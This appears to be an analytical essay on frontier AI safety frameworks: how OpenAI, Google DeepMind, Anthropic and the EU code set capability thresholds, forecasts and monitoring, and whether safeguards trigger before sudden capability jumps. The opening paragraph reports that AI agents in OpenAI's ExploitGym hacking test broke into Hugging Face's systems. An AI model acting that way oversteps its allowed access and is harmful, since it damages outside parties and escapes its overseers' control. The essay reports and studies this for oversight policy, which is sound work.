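OpenAI had already tightened its security because of a separate incident. During the hacking test ExploitGym, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, so the agents ran on models that OpenAI hadn't rated Critical. A rule that requires safeguards only before release wouldn't have prevented the harm, because it occurred during testing. At that time, OpenAI didn't monitor all training and testing in which models used tools.

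After the incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, and it estimates that the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The delays and extra computing help explain why a company might not want to act on every low-probability warning.

In biology, OpenAI has more room to act early. Its framework calls a model Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat or carry out the whole engineering process without human help. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four tests that the system card reports for this level. On one, which tests predictions of how mutations affect a human protein, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30 and Astra scored 0.40, against an indicative threshold of 0.60. Another gain of 0.10 would leave a model below the threshold, but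 a gain twice as large would reach it.

OpenAI has begun to prepare for that possibility by bringing in 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to help identify the main obstacles to such threats and choose tests and safeguards. But it based some of the indicative thresholds partly on a survey of only 14 experts, and it acknowledges that thresholds are difficult to choose. Because no one has measured a safety margin between 0.40 and 0.60, the distance between them is only a rough guide to the danger.

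### Which rules act before a jump

A rule triggered by a new model's test results can take effect only after a jump has happened, though that can still be before release. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests, Google DeepMind's checks for large gains and Anthropic's extra analyses all work this way. Because these checks come after the jump, they protect better against misuse by the public than against theft or harm during training.

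One of OpenAI's criteria for rating a model Critical in self-improvement would trigger even later. It requires the model to make research progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm this, AI would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and adds a leading one, an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. In September, OpenAI rated Astra below even the High level for self-improvement. This is consistent with Anthropic's declaration, because the two companies use different definitions and Anthropic was looking ahead to future models.

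Four rules could take effect before a jump: the EU code's forecast and safety margin, Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, OpenAI's promise to prepare when a model is likely to cross a threshold, and Anthropic's option to count expected progress. How early they take effect depends on how probable a crossing must be to trigger them. In the earlier example, a 6.2% chance of crossing the danger threshold was enough to justify early safeguards. People wouldn't normally call that "likely", so OpenAI's rule wouldn't require the company to start preparing. Anthropic's word "expect" also suggests a central estimate.

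Google DeepMind's wording is better suited to sudden jumps, because its alert thresholds are meant to flag that a model *may* reach a dangerous level before the next assessment. But the company doesn't specify how likely "may" is, so it could mean a 1% chance or a 40% chance. The EU code lets developers submit a full probability distribution, but it also accepts a date range. A developer could therefore leave out the most important risk, a small chance of a sudden jump, and still give an honest range around its central estimate.

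To fix this, a framework could name the probability at which the developer will act. For example, OpenAI could promise to start preparing stronger safeguards when it sees at least a 5% chance that its next model will reach Critical. The number would be a judgement about costs and harms, and the forecast could still be wrong. But outsiders would know what the company had promised, and after enough releases they could compare its forecasts with the results.

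Outsiders can currently check only parts of the process. OpenAI publishes many test scores and indicative thresholds, but keeps its full report on safeguards internal. Google DeepMind's framework describes how its alert thresholds work without giving their values. Under the EU code, the full forecasts and risk reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that meets the automated research threshold. Reviewers would see nearly all of the report and publish their comments, normally within 30 days. But Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, so it is unclear whether a report on its current models would trigger this review. The company could resolve this by having the next report reviewed anyway, including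 the forecast behind its declaration.
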